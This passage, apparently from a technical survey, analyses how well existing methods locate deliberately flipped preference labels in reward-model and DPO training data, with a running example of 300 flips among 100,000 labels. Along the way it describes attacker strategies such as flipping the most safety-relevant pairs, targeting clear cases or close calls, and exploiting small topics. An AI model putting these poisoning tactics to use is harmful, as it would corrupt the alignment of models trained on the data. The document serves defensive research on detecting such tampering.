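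The gap is far wider for realistic numbers. Reversing a label on a pair with a true score difference of 2 changes its log-odds from 2 to −2, a shift of size 4. With C = 4, and even with B set to zero, the bound's first term is about 51,000·k/n, while the error of the empty guess is 16·k/n. In the running example these are 154 and 0.048. The second term adds more, since 100,000 separate pairs have at least 200,000 rewards to estimate, so p/n is at least 2 however large the dataset grows.

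When k grows sublinearly, k/n goes to zero, and so does the average squared error of guessing that there are no outliers. An estimator can therefore satisfy a guarantee of this kind without identifying any outliers.

A later variant has the same gap. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) studies users who rank several goals, such as a hotel's price and cleanliness. Each ranking j gets a vector of shifts δⱼ with one entry per goal, and the penalty is η Σ‖δⱼ‖, where ‖δⱼ‖ is the length of the vector. This group penalty sets either all of a ranking's shifts to zero or none of them, which suits the problem better than penalising each entry separately because a corrupted ranking misplaces several goals at once.

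The supporting lemma again bounds a sum of squared errors and does not show which rankings get nonzero shifts. It also requires η ≥ D³/3, where D is the number of goals. Each place in a ranking except the last, which involves no choice, adds at most √2 to the slope of the loss. The whole slope is therefore at most √2(D − 1), which is smaller than D³/3 for two or more goals. No shift can then lower the loss by more than it adds to the penalty, so every shift is zero and the lemma also covers only ordinary maximum likelihood. In practice, Cao and colleagues tune η. With 20% of the rankings corrupted, users lost less utility under their method than under its rivals, but they did not measure which rankings it flagged.

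### What a guarantee of location would need

A theorem on exact location, which statisticians call support recovery, would have to show that the labels with nonzero shifts are exactly the flips. Because R³M applies a threshold, this is true only if every flip has a fitted margin below log(1/λ − 1) and every other label has a margin at or above it. The scores must therefore be accurate on each pair, not just on average, which requires the redundancy discussed in the previous section.

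Even accurate scores can't distinguish an honest error from a flip on the same pair, because both have the same margin. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming that flips are large compared with the noise. A one-bit label has no size, so the only comparable assumption is that honest judges almost never err on the pairs in question.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) works out how rare honest errors must be for a test to find every flip without a false alarm. It assumes that the true scores are known and that each of n pairs has one label. The best possible test then succeeds with probability approaching one as n grows, if every score difference exceeds log n by some fixed percentage. For 100,000 labels, log n is 11.5, and an honest judge would err on a pair with that score difference about once in 100,000 times.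 Honest judges in the running example err 13% of the time.

Their matching impossibility result assumes that each label is as likely to be flipped as not, which is much worse than 0.3%. Rare flips are easier in one respect, since a defender who flags nothing makes few mistakes, but each flag then needs stronger evidence. Suppose again that the true scores are known, that honest judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the attacker picks 0.3% of the labels at random. If the model gives a label probability q, the odds that it is a flip are

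0.003(1 − q) : 0.997q.

By these odds, a flagged label is more likely to be flipped than honest only when q is below the corruption fraction, 0.003. For R³M, that means a λ above 0.997. With λ = 0.8, a label at the cut-off has a 1.2% chance of being a flip. Flips are easier to catch than this calculation suggests if the attacker targets clear cases, and harder if the attacker targets close calls.

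Luo and colleagues prove a result about locating flipped labels for their own method, RW-DPO. The method gives each label a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a shift. The weight is the probability that the label records the judge's true preference rather than its opposite. The penalty on low weights stops growing beyond a certain point, so a label that conflicts strongly enough with the model can reach weight 0, and training then treats it as reversed. In this respect, the method resembles She and Owen's hard thresholding.

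The proof covers a linear model with a fixed number of features, in which typical margins grow faster than log n. There, the fraction of flips missed and the fraction of honest labels wrongly flagged both go to zero, even if the corruption fraction does not. But the first fit must already point in nearly the right direction. Random flips usually allow this in a symmetric design. Flips that depend on the features can prevent it even when they are a minority. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which RW-DPO starts near the attacker's preferred answer and stays there.

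### What the R³M experiments measured

Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. They generated the preference labels from the robots' true reward and corrupted them in three ways. In "stochastic" noise, errors were more likely when the two options had similar true rewards. In "myopic" noise, the simulated judge gave too much weight to recent events. In "irrational" noise, they reversed the labels with the largest true reward differences in each batch of 64, and all the other labels were correct.

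The irrational setting comes closest to deliberate tampering. Its three noise rates correspond to 4, 8 and 16 flips per batch. The table shows the trained robot's reward as a share of what it earned when trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot and training method | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah, R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
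| Ant, ordinary | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant, R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper, ordinary | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper, R³M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine comparisons, though the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. For Hopper at the lowest rate, R³M's standard deviation was 0.43. With a quarter of the labels flipped, both methods largely failed. The comparison also favours R³M somewhat, because the researchers chose the settings by the trained robot's performance and tried nine values of λ for R³M on top of the settings both methods shared. A defender without the true reward could not tune λ this way.

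The λ that trains the best robot often flags many labels the model agrees with, which matters for locating tampered labels. In 15 of the 27 settings, which covered three robots and three kinds of noise, the best λ was below 0.5. In seven of those 15 it was 0.1, which flags every label to which the model assigns a probability below 90%.

At one noise rate for each kind of noise, the researchers also compared labels with positive shifts to labels with none. Wrong labels were much more common in the first group. This is direct evidence that the shifts help identify wrong labels, but the comparison doesn't give recall. The irrational setting contained no honest errors, so it could not show whether R³M can distinguish them from flips.

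The language experiments used Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023, and two datasets of human preferences, Anthropic HH for dialogue and a set of Reddit summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training, on 800 prompts per task. A response counted as a win only if Claude preferred it in both presentation orders.

| | Dialogue | Summaries |
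|---|---|---|
| Win rate, DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Win rate, DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Labels with positive shifts | 1.2% | 10.8% |

With 800 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 2.4 points, assuming the results are independent, so each gain is a little under two standard errors. On summaries, a baseline that discarded pairs with low reward differences and trained again reached 62.6%, slightly better than R³M, but used twice the computation.

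Bukharin and colleagues read the flagged shares as a sign that both datasets contain noisy preferences and that the summaries may contain more. But the shares can't be used to estimate the error rate, because λ sets the cut-off. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values from 0.65 to 0.85, so R³M flagged labels with probabilities below a cut-off of between 15% and 35%. The number of labels below the cut-off depends on the model's confidence as well as on the number of wrong labels. On Anthropic HH, Min and colleagues found a 13% error rate in their review, about eleven times the share that R³M flagged.

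The timing of the updates may also matter. Training made a single pass over the data, and every DPO margin starts at zero, so the model initially gives each label a probability of 50%. If the reported shares come from the shifts computed during that pass, R³M could not have flagged wrong labels among the first it processed.

Flagging the same proportions of labels would be of limited use in the running example. Flagging 1.2% of the 100,000 labels would give 1,200 suspects, so precision would be only 25% even if they included all 300 flips. Flagging 10.8% would limit precision to at most 2.8%.

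Claude 3 also judged a sample of the training pairs and agreed less often with the recorded label when the pair's shift was positive. This suggests that R³M finds questionable labels, but not that anyone tampered with them, since both the flags and Claude's disagreement could come from pairs whose two responses were about equally good. In a further experiment, the researchers planted random flips in both datasets. They knew which labels they had reversed, so they could have counted how many R³M flagged, but they reported only the quality of the trained models, which was again better than with plain DPO.

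### Tests that counted the flips

Luo and colleagues made this count two years later, first in a simulation with a linear model. They flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, only in clear cases, where an honest judge errs at most 3% of the time. They compared four methods: penalised shifts like those in R³M; trimming, which discards the labels that fit worst; PLC-DPO, which blends each label with its reversal in proportions that depend on the margin; and their own RW-DPO. The last column below applies the measured rates to the running example, but only as a rough guide, since the rates would change with the corruption fraction.

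| Method | Flips flagged | Other labels flagged | Precision | Precision with 0.3% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised shifts | 99% | 34.5% | 19% | 0.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 35% | 1.9% |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 26% |
| Trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 41% |

Penalised shifts found nearly every flip but also flagged a third of the correct labels, probably for the same reason as in the robot experiments. Luo and colleagues tuned each method on clean validation data, and a penalty weak enough to limit the damage from flips also gives shifts to many correct labels. RW-DPO and simple trimming were far more precise. RW-DPO's first pass is itself a margin threshold, which flags labels whose margin is negative by more than a set multiple of the typical spread.

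The results were much weaker on a real language model. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of 19,852 UltraFeedback labels and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flips and 11% to 13% of the other labels. Its precision was 24% to 50%, compared with 10% to 30% for labels picked at random. At the same rates, a defender in the running example would get a list of about 12,000 labels, of which about 92 (0.8%) would be flips.

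The models trained with RW-DPO nevertheless did well. Luo and colleagues compared each model trained on flipped labels with a model trained by plain DPO on the unaltered labels. Plain DPO on flipped labels won 46% of these comparisons at a 10% corruption fraction and 35% at 30%. RW-DPO won 53% to 55% throughout, so it outperformed plain DPO on unaltered labels despite missing about 70% of the flips.

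PLC-DPO won about as often, between 53.7% and 54.2% of the time, but it did not locate the flips. Flipped labels received 10%, 20% and 30% of its total correction at the three corruption fractions, exactly what an even spread over all labels would give.

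## How well existing tools rank suspect labels

Each tool gives every label a suspicion score, and the defender checks the labels starting with the highest score. R³M and RW-DPO score each label using a model trained on the same labels, so they cannot correct a preference the model learned from the flipped labels. Other tools use outside evidence, such as a small set of trusted labels, reward models trained on other data, or a language model's comparison of the two responses.

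### Influence on a small trusted set

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min and colleagues apply this to reward models. Their defender has a few pairs with reliable labels and asks of every other label whether extra weight on it would raise the loss on those trusted pairs. The score of label i is

Iᵢ = −∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the label's own loss, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score means the label makes the model worse on the trusted pairs.

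A linear reward model shows what the score responds to. Write vᵢ for the features of the response marked preferred minus those of the other, and let j run over the trusted pairs. Then

Iᵢ = −σ(−mᵢ) Σⱼ σ(−mⱼ) vⱼᵀ H⁻¹ vᵢ.

The factor σ(−mᵢ) is the strength of the label's effect on the scores, so labels that contradict the model still have more influence. The sum is positive if the label favours the same features as the trusted labels and negative if it favours the opposite ones. Flipping a label reverses vᵢ, which changes the sign of the sum.

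The calculation takes a lot of storage and time for a language model. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters, so each gradient takes up 160 MB and 100,000 gradients would need 15.6 TB. They start from DataInf, an existing approximation that replaces the inverse of H with dot products between gradients. They then compress each gradient by shuffling its entries, giving them random signs and adding them up in 65,536 bins, which roughly preserves the dot products. This cuts the storage to 24.4 GB. For 100,000 labels, the size of the running example, compression takes 11.1 hours and scoring another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. The two versions rank labels about equally well.

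### Tests on planted flips

Min and colleagues ran two tests, each on 15,000 Anthropic HH pairs with a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. In the length test, they took a random 20% of the pairs and made the longer response the winner, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. The trusted set contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response had won. In the sycophancy test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how much each response flattered the user or echoed the user's views. The researchers then reversed 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more sycophantic response. The trusted set for this test contained 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response had won.

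| Suspicion score | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance to the trusted set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Influence clearly did best, and its performance levelled off with only about 50 trusted pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

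The content of the trusted set mattered much more than its size. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts and responses differ from those in Anthropic HH, the AUC for length fell to 0.620. With trusted pairs in which the longer response had won, it fell to 0.202, so the flipped labels ranked among the least suspicious. Reversing that ranking would give 0.798, almost the same as the best result. The score apparently measured how strongly each label favoured length, and the trusted set determined which end of the scale was treated as suspicious.

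Knowing the attacker's aim helps a lot by itself. Every planted flip in the length test favoured the longer response, so a rule that flags every label favouring the longer response catches all the flips. In the HH validation data, the longer response won 57% of the pairs. If the training data are similar, this crude rule has an AUC of about 0.70, better than every score in the table except influence. A defender who can't guess the attacker's aim would need a trusted set that mixes both kinds of pair, which also worked, but less well.

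### From AUC to a list of suspects

We can apply these results to the running example by assuming that the scores of flips and the scores of all other labels are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. An AUC of 0.80 then puts the two means √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 1.19 standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Suppose the defender flags every label that scores higher than 99% of unflipped labels. This cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score of unflipped labels and 1.14 above that of flipped labels, so 12.8% of flipped labels exceed it. The defender therefore flags 38 flipped labels and 997 unflipped ones, a precision of 3.7%. That is 12 times better than picking labels at random, but it misses 262 flipped labels.

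Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. If the defender flags the top 0.1%, only 9 of the 108 flagged labels are flips. To catch 240 of the 300 flips, the defender has to flag about 36,500 labels. Producing the list from the earlier example of near location, in which 290 of 310 labels are flips, would require an AUC of about 0.9999.

The normal approximation fits the published results fairly well. At the cut-off that caught 80% of the flips, influence left 66.4% of the other labels unflagged in the length test and 48.9% in the sycophancy test. The approximation predicts 63.6% and 47.8%. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.237 in the length test and 0.121 in the sycophancy test, while the approximation predicts about 0.27 and 0.11. The estimate of 38 flips may be slightly optimistic because the approximation overpredicts average precision in the length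 test. The estimate also assumes that the AUC stays the same when flips are 22 times rarer than in that test.

Influence scores can separate flipped labels from the others much better when the right answer is obvious. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, one cut-off flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others. At those rates, the running example would yield about 270 flips among 670 flagged labels, a precision of 40%. On chest X-rays, the scores of the two groups overlapped much more. Preferences probably resemble the X-rays more than the digits, since honest judges often disagree about which response is better.

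### Honest errors at the top of the list

Min and colleagues also scored the original HH labels, without planting any flips. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random pairs without seeing the recorded labels.

| Pairs judged | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
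| Sycophancy: 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is useful for someone who wants to clean a dataset, but it is a problem for someone looking for tampering. As far as anyone knows, all these wrong labels are honest errors, and they could displace any deliberately flipped labels from the top of the ranking.

The survey also shows how uncertain the running example's 13% error rate is. The second random sample came from a different part of Anthropic HH, and 33% of its labels were wrong. At that rate, the dataset would have 110 honest errors for every flip, and the precision of even the perfect reviewer from the first section would fall from 2.3% to 0.9%.

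A reward model can regain accuracy lost to planted flips even if most of the labels reversed to repair it were not flips. In the length test, the researchers reversed as many top-ranked labels as they had planted flips and retrained the model. Under the normal approximation, only about a third of the reversed labels were planted flips. Even so, accuracy on pairs in which the shorter response should win rose from 49.9% to 59.4%, slightly above the 58.5% of a model trained on the original labels. However, accuracy on pairs in which the longer response should win fell from 44.9% to 40.8%.

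### Reward gaps and other margin scores

Ranking labels by reward gap doesn't require a trusted set. In the version that Yeh and Li tested, the defender trains eight reward models on the dataset from different random starting points, averages the eight reward gaps for each label, and treats the labels with the lowest 10% to 40% of averages as wrong. Averaging reduces errors specific to one training run, but it can't remove a mistake that all eight models learned from the same flipped labels, as they would on a topic where most labels are flipped.

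Random flips are less of a threat to the reward models. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had to swap 16% of the labels to halve the average margin of a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one with 2 billion parameters. At 0.3%, random flips would hardly affect the margins of the other labels. They are hard to pick out because honest errors have low margins too.

Min and colleagues' comparison includes a confidence score, σ(m), which rises with the margin m, the reward gap from one model. The score and the gap therefore rank labels identically, so the score's results show how well the gap finds flips. Its AUC in the length test was 0.616, which corresponds to about 8 flips among 1,005 flagged labels in the running example. One possible reason for the weak result is that the model had trained on each label four times before scoring it and may have memorised some flips. Scoring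 each label with models that never trained on it would avoid this.

Too little training also lowers precision. When Luo and colleagues trained their language model for a second pass over the data, the precision of RW-DPO's flags rose from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the corruption fraction.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) standardises each margin by a running mean and standard deviation, then converts it into three weights, for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie. With 20% of labels corrupted, the reversed-label weight identified flips with an AUC of 0.731, which would give 22 flips among 1,019 flagged labels in the running example. On clean pairs, the same weight predicted disagreement with a separate reward model better, with an AUC of 0.779. Cho and colleagues caution against reading the weights as an audit of the dataset. Luo and colleagues found that the method's corrections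 fell on flips no more often than chance, which supports that warning.

Another approach changes the loss so that labels with large negative margins have little influence on training. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, multiply each label's weight in the gradient by σ(m)^γ, where m is the label's margin and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1, the resulting weight is 0.105 at a margin of −2 and only 0.0025 at −6. The trained model's probability for each label serves as the suspicion score, and the method also estimates what share of the labels is wrong.

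Fujisawa and colleagues report accurate detection in controlled datasets, but their method assumes that a model of the clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability. If 87% of readers would prefer the same response in a pair, the flipped label still has a probability of 13%, so the assumption holds only for pairs on which nearly all readers agree. The estimated share of wrong labels would also include honest errors as well as deliberate flips.

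*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents a method that learns during training how likely each pair's label is to have been flipped. The learned probabilities clearly separated planted flips from other labels. But Luo and colleagues point out that the method is consistent only if its model of how flips arise is correct, and an attacker has no reason to follow that model.

### Committees of public reward models

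A defender can also use reward models that other people have trained. Yeh and Li picked six high-scoring public models from a leaderboard and checked how many scored the rejected response above the chosen one. One version of the method flags a label when more than half of the models do, and a stricter version requires all six.

Flipped labels in the defender's file cannot have affected these models unless the models were trained on the same tampered data. A committee is therefore one of the few tools that could support the honest labels on a topic where most labels are tampered. However, the six votes are not independent evidence, because public reward models are often trained on overlapping datasets. They may all score long answers too highly, for example, and so reject the same honest labels.

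### Language models as judges

A defender can have a language model compare the two responses directly, then flag every label the model disagrees with. Min and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, showing each model three worked examples. At the same false-positive rate, influence had 5.3% higher recall than GPT-4o in the length test and 14.8% higher recall in the sycophancy test. Compared with Gemini, its recall was 25.6% higher in the length test and 11.9% higher in the sycophancy test. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help.

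LLM judges disagree with human labels so often that flagging every disagreement produces a very long list of suspects. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a model with 24 billion parameters matched human preference labels 70.0% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same model's internal activations and 3,349 human labels reached 75.3%. If an attacker flips random labels in the running example, a judge with 70.0% agreement flags about 210 flipped labels and 29,910 others, for a precision of 0.7%. At 75.3% agreement, precision is 0.9%.

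Judges are also inconsistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models the same comparisons 50 times each, and their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models never changed their verdict when the same comparison was repeated in the same order, but swapping the two responses changed 19 to 47 of 100 verdicts. A defender should therefore run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as no evidence either way.

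A judge biased towards long responses may have high overall accuracy and still miss most flipped labels that favour the longer response. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures a judge's agreement with human preferences separately for cases in which people preferred one particular model's response and cases in which they preferred its opponent's. The same separation would help a defender detect such a bias.

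The strongest models of late 2026 presumably judge better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But the precision of a judge that only picks the better response is still limited to the perfect reviewer's 2.3%.

A judge that also rates how clear each case is could do better, depending on which labels the attacker flipped. Suppose 20,000 pairs are so clear that honest annotators err on only 2% of them, and all 300 flips are among these pairs. A perfect judge that flags wrong labels only on clear pairs would find the 300 flips and 394 honest errors, a precision of 43%. If the attacker had flipped only close calls, the judge's list would contain none of the flips.

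### Cleaning methods judged by the trained model

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 cleaning methods on Anthropic HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. The methods include reward gaps, committees, a GPT-4o judge and rules based on the quality of the prompts or responses. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. A separate reward model scored the trained models' responses, and GPT-4o compared them with responses from a model trained on the original data.

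Five of the methods for finding suspect labels were tested both with the labels removed and with the labels reversed. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removing the labels that a majority of the committee rejected gave the highest reward of any method on all four datasets. Removal and reversal differed most on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing these labels raised the average reward from 6.3 to 8.5 and reversing them lowered it to 3.2.

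Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the rejected HelpSteer2 pairs to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be useless, so reversing the label doesn't fix anything. Some of the labels were also already correct. Reversing a flipped label repairs it, but on a list with 38 flips and 997 other labels, whether reversing them all helps depends on the effect on the others.

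Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, the benchmark cannot measure recall or false positives. One method illustrates the problem. It ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts, yet GPT-4o gave it the best win-or-tie rate of all methods on Anthropic HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward-gap method had a different advantage, because Yeh and Li tried removal rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported its best result. Even the lowest rate would remove 10,000 labels from the running example, so precision could not exceed 3%.

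### Scores based on what an attacker would target

A defender can look for the labels an attacker would most want to flip, rather than for wrong labels. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and extracted 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into simpler features. They kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. They scored each response by the per-token strength of its safe features minus that of its unsafe features. A pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score.

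Shi and colleagues used this score both to attack and to clean the data. Flipping the labels of the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores lowered a small reward model's result on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 83.1, while random flips did no harm. In a separate experiment on the original labels, removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the result to 94.2.

They did not use the score to search for their own flips, but it should work well against that attack. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the score, so the pairs that had the highest scores before the attack have the lowest afterwards. A defender who computes the same features would find them at the bottom of the ranking. The features would need to come from a model the flips had not distorted, such as one trained on an older copy of the data.

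A score that ignores which response was labeled as preferred cannot show whether that label was flipped. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measure how far the features of the two responses differ, which determines how strongly a flip would change training in their simplified model. They remove the K pairs with the largest differences, where K is an upper bound on the number of flips, and deliberately do not try to identify which labels the attacker reversed. With K = 300 in the running example, the removed pairs would include many flips if the attacker had chosen the most influential pairs, but only about one if the attacker had chosen at random.

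## Thresholds between noticing, partly locating and fully locating flips

The best ranking in the tests so far, an influence score with an AUC of 0.80, is far too weak to identify the flips in the running example. Statistical theory can show how much stronger the evidence would have to be. In several idealised versions of the problem, a search for the flips goes from almost certain to fail to almost certain to succeed as one quantity crosses a threshold. Statisticians call this change a phase transition.

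If the honest data are exact, a method fails when the share of corrupted entries rises above a threshold, but if the evidence about every label is noisy, it fails when the share of flips falls below one.

### Exact data with a few gross errors

Take the linear model y = Xθ + e again, with n observations and p unknown weights. Suppose that each observation can be any real number and that every honest one equals its entry in Xθ exactly. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, choose the θ that minimises

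Σ|yᵢ − (Xθ)ᵢ|.

This is ℓ1 minimisation, and standard software solves it quickly. A case with one weight shows why absolute values help. If five observations of the same quantity are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, least squares returns the mean, 3.4, and every observation has a nonzero residual. Minimising absolute residuals returns the median, 2, and only the fifth observation has a nonzero residual. When the method works, it recovers θ exactly, so the nonzero residuals are the corrupted entries.

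Candes and Tao proved that this works for every very small set of corrupted entries. In their simulations, which used 512 or 1,024 observations and put errors in random places, it also worked with far more corrupted entries. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, give the exact threshold for large random problems, and this threshold depends only on p/n. The last column below follows from an explicit formula for their curve. Part of that formula appears in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (2010).

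| Weights per observation (p/n) | Proved for any set of errors | Random errors, simulated | Random errors, theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | | | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.036% | 34% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.023% | 17% | 19% |
| 0.90 | | | 2% |

The first row is the running example with 4,096 features. The correctable fraction falls to zero as the number of weights approaches the number of observations, which agrees with the earlier finding that fitting a separate score for every response leaves no evidence.

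A threshold of 75% is possible, even though corrupted entries then outnumber honest ones three to one, because the errors in this setting are unrelated to the features. The honest entries are all consistent with the same θ, while the corrupted ones are inconsistent with one another.

An attacker who knows the features can do much more damage. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding*, use the following condition. Let z be any change in the weights, so that (Xz)ᵢ is the resulting change in observation i. ℓ1 minimisation withstands every possible error on a set T if and only if, for every nonzero z,

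Σ over T of |(Xz)ᵢ| < Σ outside T of |(Xz)ᵢ|.

The corrupted entries must account for less than half of the total change for every z. With normally distributed features and many observations per weight, the 23.9% of entries that respond most strongly to a given z account for half of it, so an attacker who corrupts those entries can defeat the method. If the positions and signs of the errors are fixed without regard to the features, the limit on the share of corrupted entries approaches 100%.

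Preference data can be more fragile than either figure suggests. If 500 labels share a feature that no other label has, changing that feature's weight affects only those 500. By the local majority rule, the condition then fails once 250 of them are flipped, which is 0.25% of the labels in the running example. Donoho and Tanner found the same thresholds in almost three million computer runs with eight kinds of non-normal random matrix, but those matrices did not contain small topics like this.

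In *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization*, Wright and Ma (2008) proved that a related method, which minimises Σ|θⱼ| + Σ|eᵢ|, can correct almost any error pattern even when nearly all observations are corrupted. Their motivating example was face recognition, which worked almost perfectly with 60% of an image's pixels replaced at random. The proof needs three conditions that suit faces better than preferences: the true weights must be non-negative, very few can be nonzero, and the columns of X must point in almost the same direction, as images of different faces do.

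### Why one-bit labels are different

Unlike a corrupted pixel, which can take a value that no plausible face would produce, a flipped label can only take the other of two ordinary values. Wright and Ma note that the counterpart of their result for binary data is unclear. It can't extend to random flips at every rate, because independently reversing each bit with probability one half leaves no information about the original data.

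One-bit labels also violate the assumption that honest data fit exactly. If the true score difference is 0.5, an honest label of +1 leaves a residual of 0.5. Nearly every entry of e is then nonzero, so e is no longer sparse.

Honest errors cause a worse problem. Tampered labels and honest errors together make up 13.3% of the running example, well below the 75% threshold, so an improved method that overcame the rounding might find them all. Its precision would still be only 2.3%, the same as the perfect reviewer's.

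*Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (2013) considers binary outcomes and p possible effects, of which far fewer than √p are real. If each effect influences far fewer than log p outcomes, no test can detect them, however strong they are. A shift parameter influences only one label, so it meets this condition when p is large. The result assumes that outcomes without an effect are fair coin tosses, so it applies most directly to pairs on which honest judges split evenly.

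### Detecting rare flips from noisy scores

A more suitable theory uses suspicion scores, with the same normal approximation as in the previous section. If the scores are scaled so that unflipped labels have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and flips have mean τ, the AUC is Φ(τ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For the influence score, τ is 1.19.

In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) ask when a test can tell a dataset with k shifted scores from one with none. The simplest test adds up all the scores. The k flips raise the expected sum by kτ, and the sum has a standard deviation of √n, so the flips shift it by kτ/√n standard deviations.

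When k is much smaller than √n, the high scores carry more information than the sum, and the best place to look is often around 2τ instead of τ. Ignoring slowly varying factors, about k·exp(−τ²/2) flips score above 2τ. The number of other labels above 2τ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √n·exp(−τ²). The flips stand out if their count above 2τ exceeds this standard deviation, which happens when τ² > ln(n/k²).

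If flips are rarer still, 2τ lies beyond the highest score that an unflipped label is likely to reach, about √(2 ln n). It is then enough for one flip to score above that level. The highest of k flips scores about τ + √(2 ln k). Together, these arguments give the detection boundary:

- τ = √(ln(n/k²)) when k is between n^(1/4) and √n
- τ = √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln k) when k is below n^(1/4)

As n grows, the best test's combined rate of false alarms and misses approaches zero above the boundary and one below it. When k is well above √n, even a shift that shrinks towards zero can be detected.

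For the running example, √n is 316, just above k = 300, and the first formula puts the boundary at τ = 0.32. The measured score has τ = 1.19, well above the boundary, so by this theory the flips are detectable.

With only 100,000 labels, the theory is not a good guide this close to k = √n. At τ = 0.32 the sum would move by only 0.3 standard deviations, too little to notice, and at τ = 1.19 it would still move by only 300 × 1.19/316 = 1.1 standard deviations. The next table shows how often different tests would detect the flips at a 5% false-alarm rate. The last two rows rely on a large-sample approximation.

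| Test | What the defender must know | Movement in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | distribution of unflipped scores | 1.1 | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | the same, plus k and τ | 1.7 | 51% |
| Best test with fitted mean and spread | only that unflipped scores are normal | 0.8 | 20% |

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the scores are with and without flips, and no test does better when k and τ are known. A defender rarely knows them, so Donoho and Jin recommend higher criticism, an idea they trace to the statistician John Tukey. Tukey gave the example of a researcher who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

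Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels. At each level it divides the excess of significant results by its standard deviation, then takes the largest value. Donoho and Jin prove that this statistic detects flips everywhere above the boundary and does not need k or τ as inputs.

For the running example, however, the most informative cut-off is near 1.8. About 3,590 labels would score above it if there were no flips, and 300 flips add about 70. Chance variation has a standard deviation of 59, so the excess is only 1.2 standard deviations. Higher criticism takes the largest of these values across many cut-offs, and that maximum is typically around 2.2 in large datasets with no flips, so it would usually miss the 300 flips.

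More data would help, because the sum's movement grows with √n if the corruption fraction and τ stay the same. At about 850,000 labels, the sum test would have a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate if the defender knew exactly how unflipped labels score.

### The scores of honest labels

That condition is hard to meet. In the running example, the flips raise the average score by only 0.0036 standard deviations, so an equally small error in the assumed average would hide that shift or produce a similar one without any flips.

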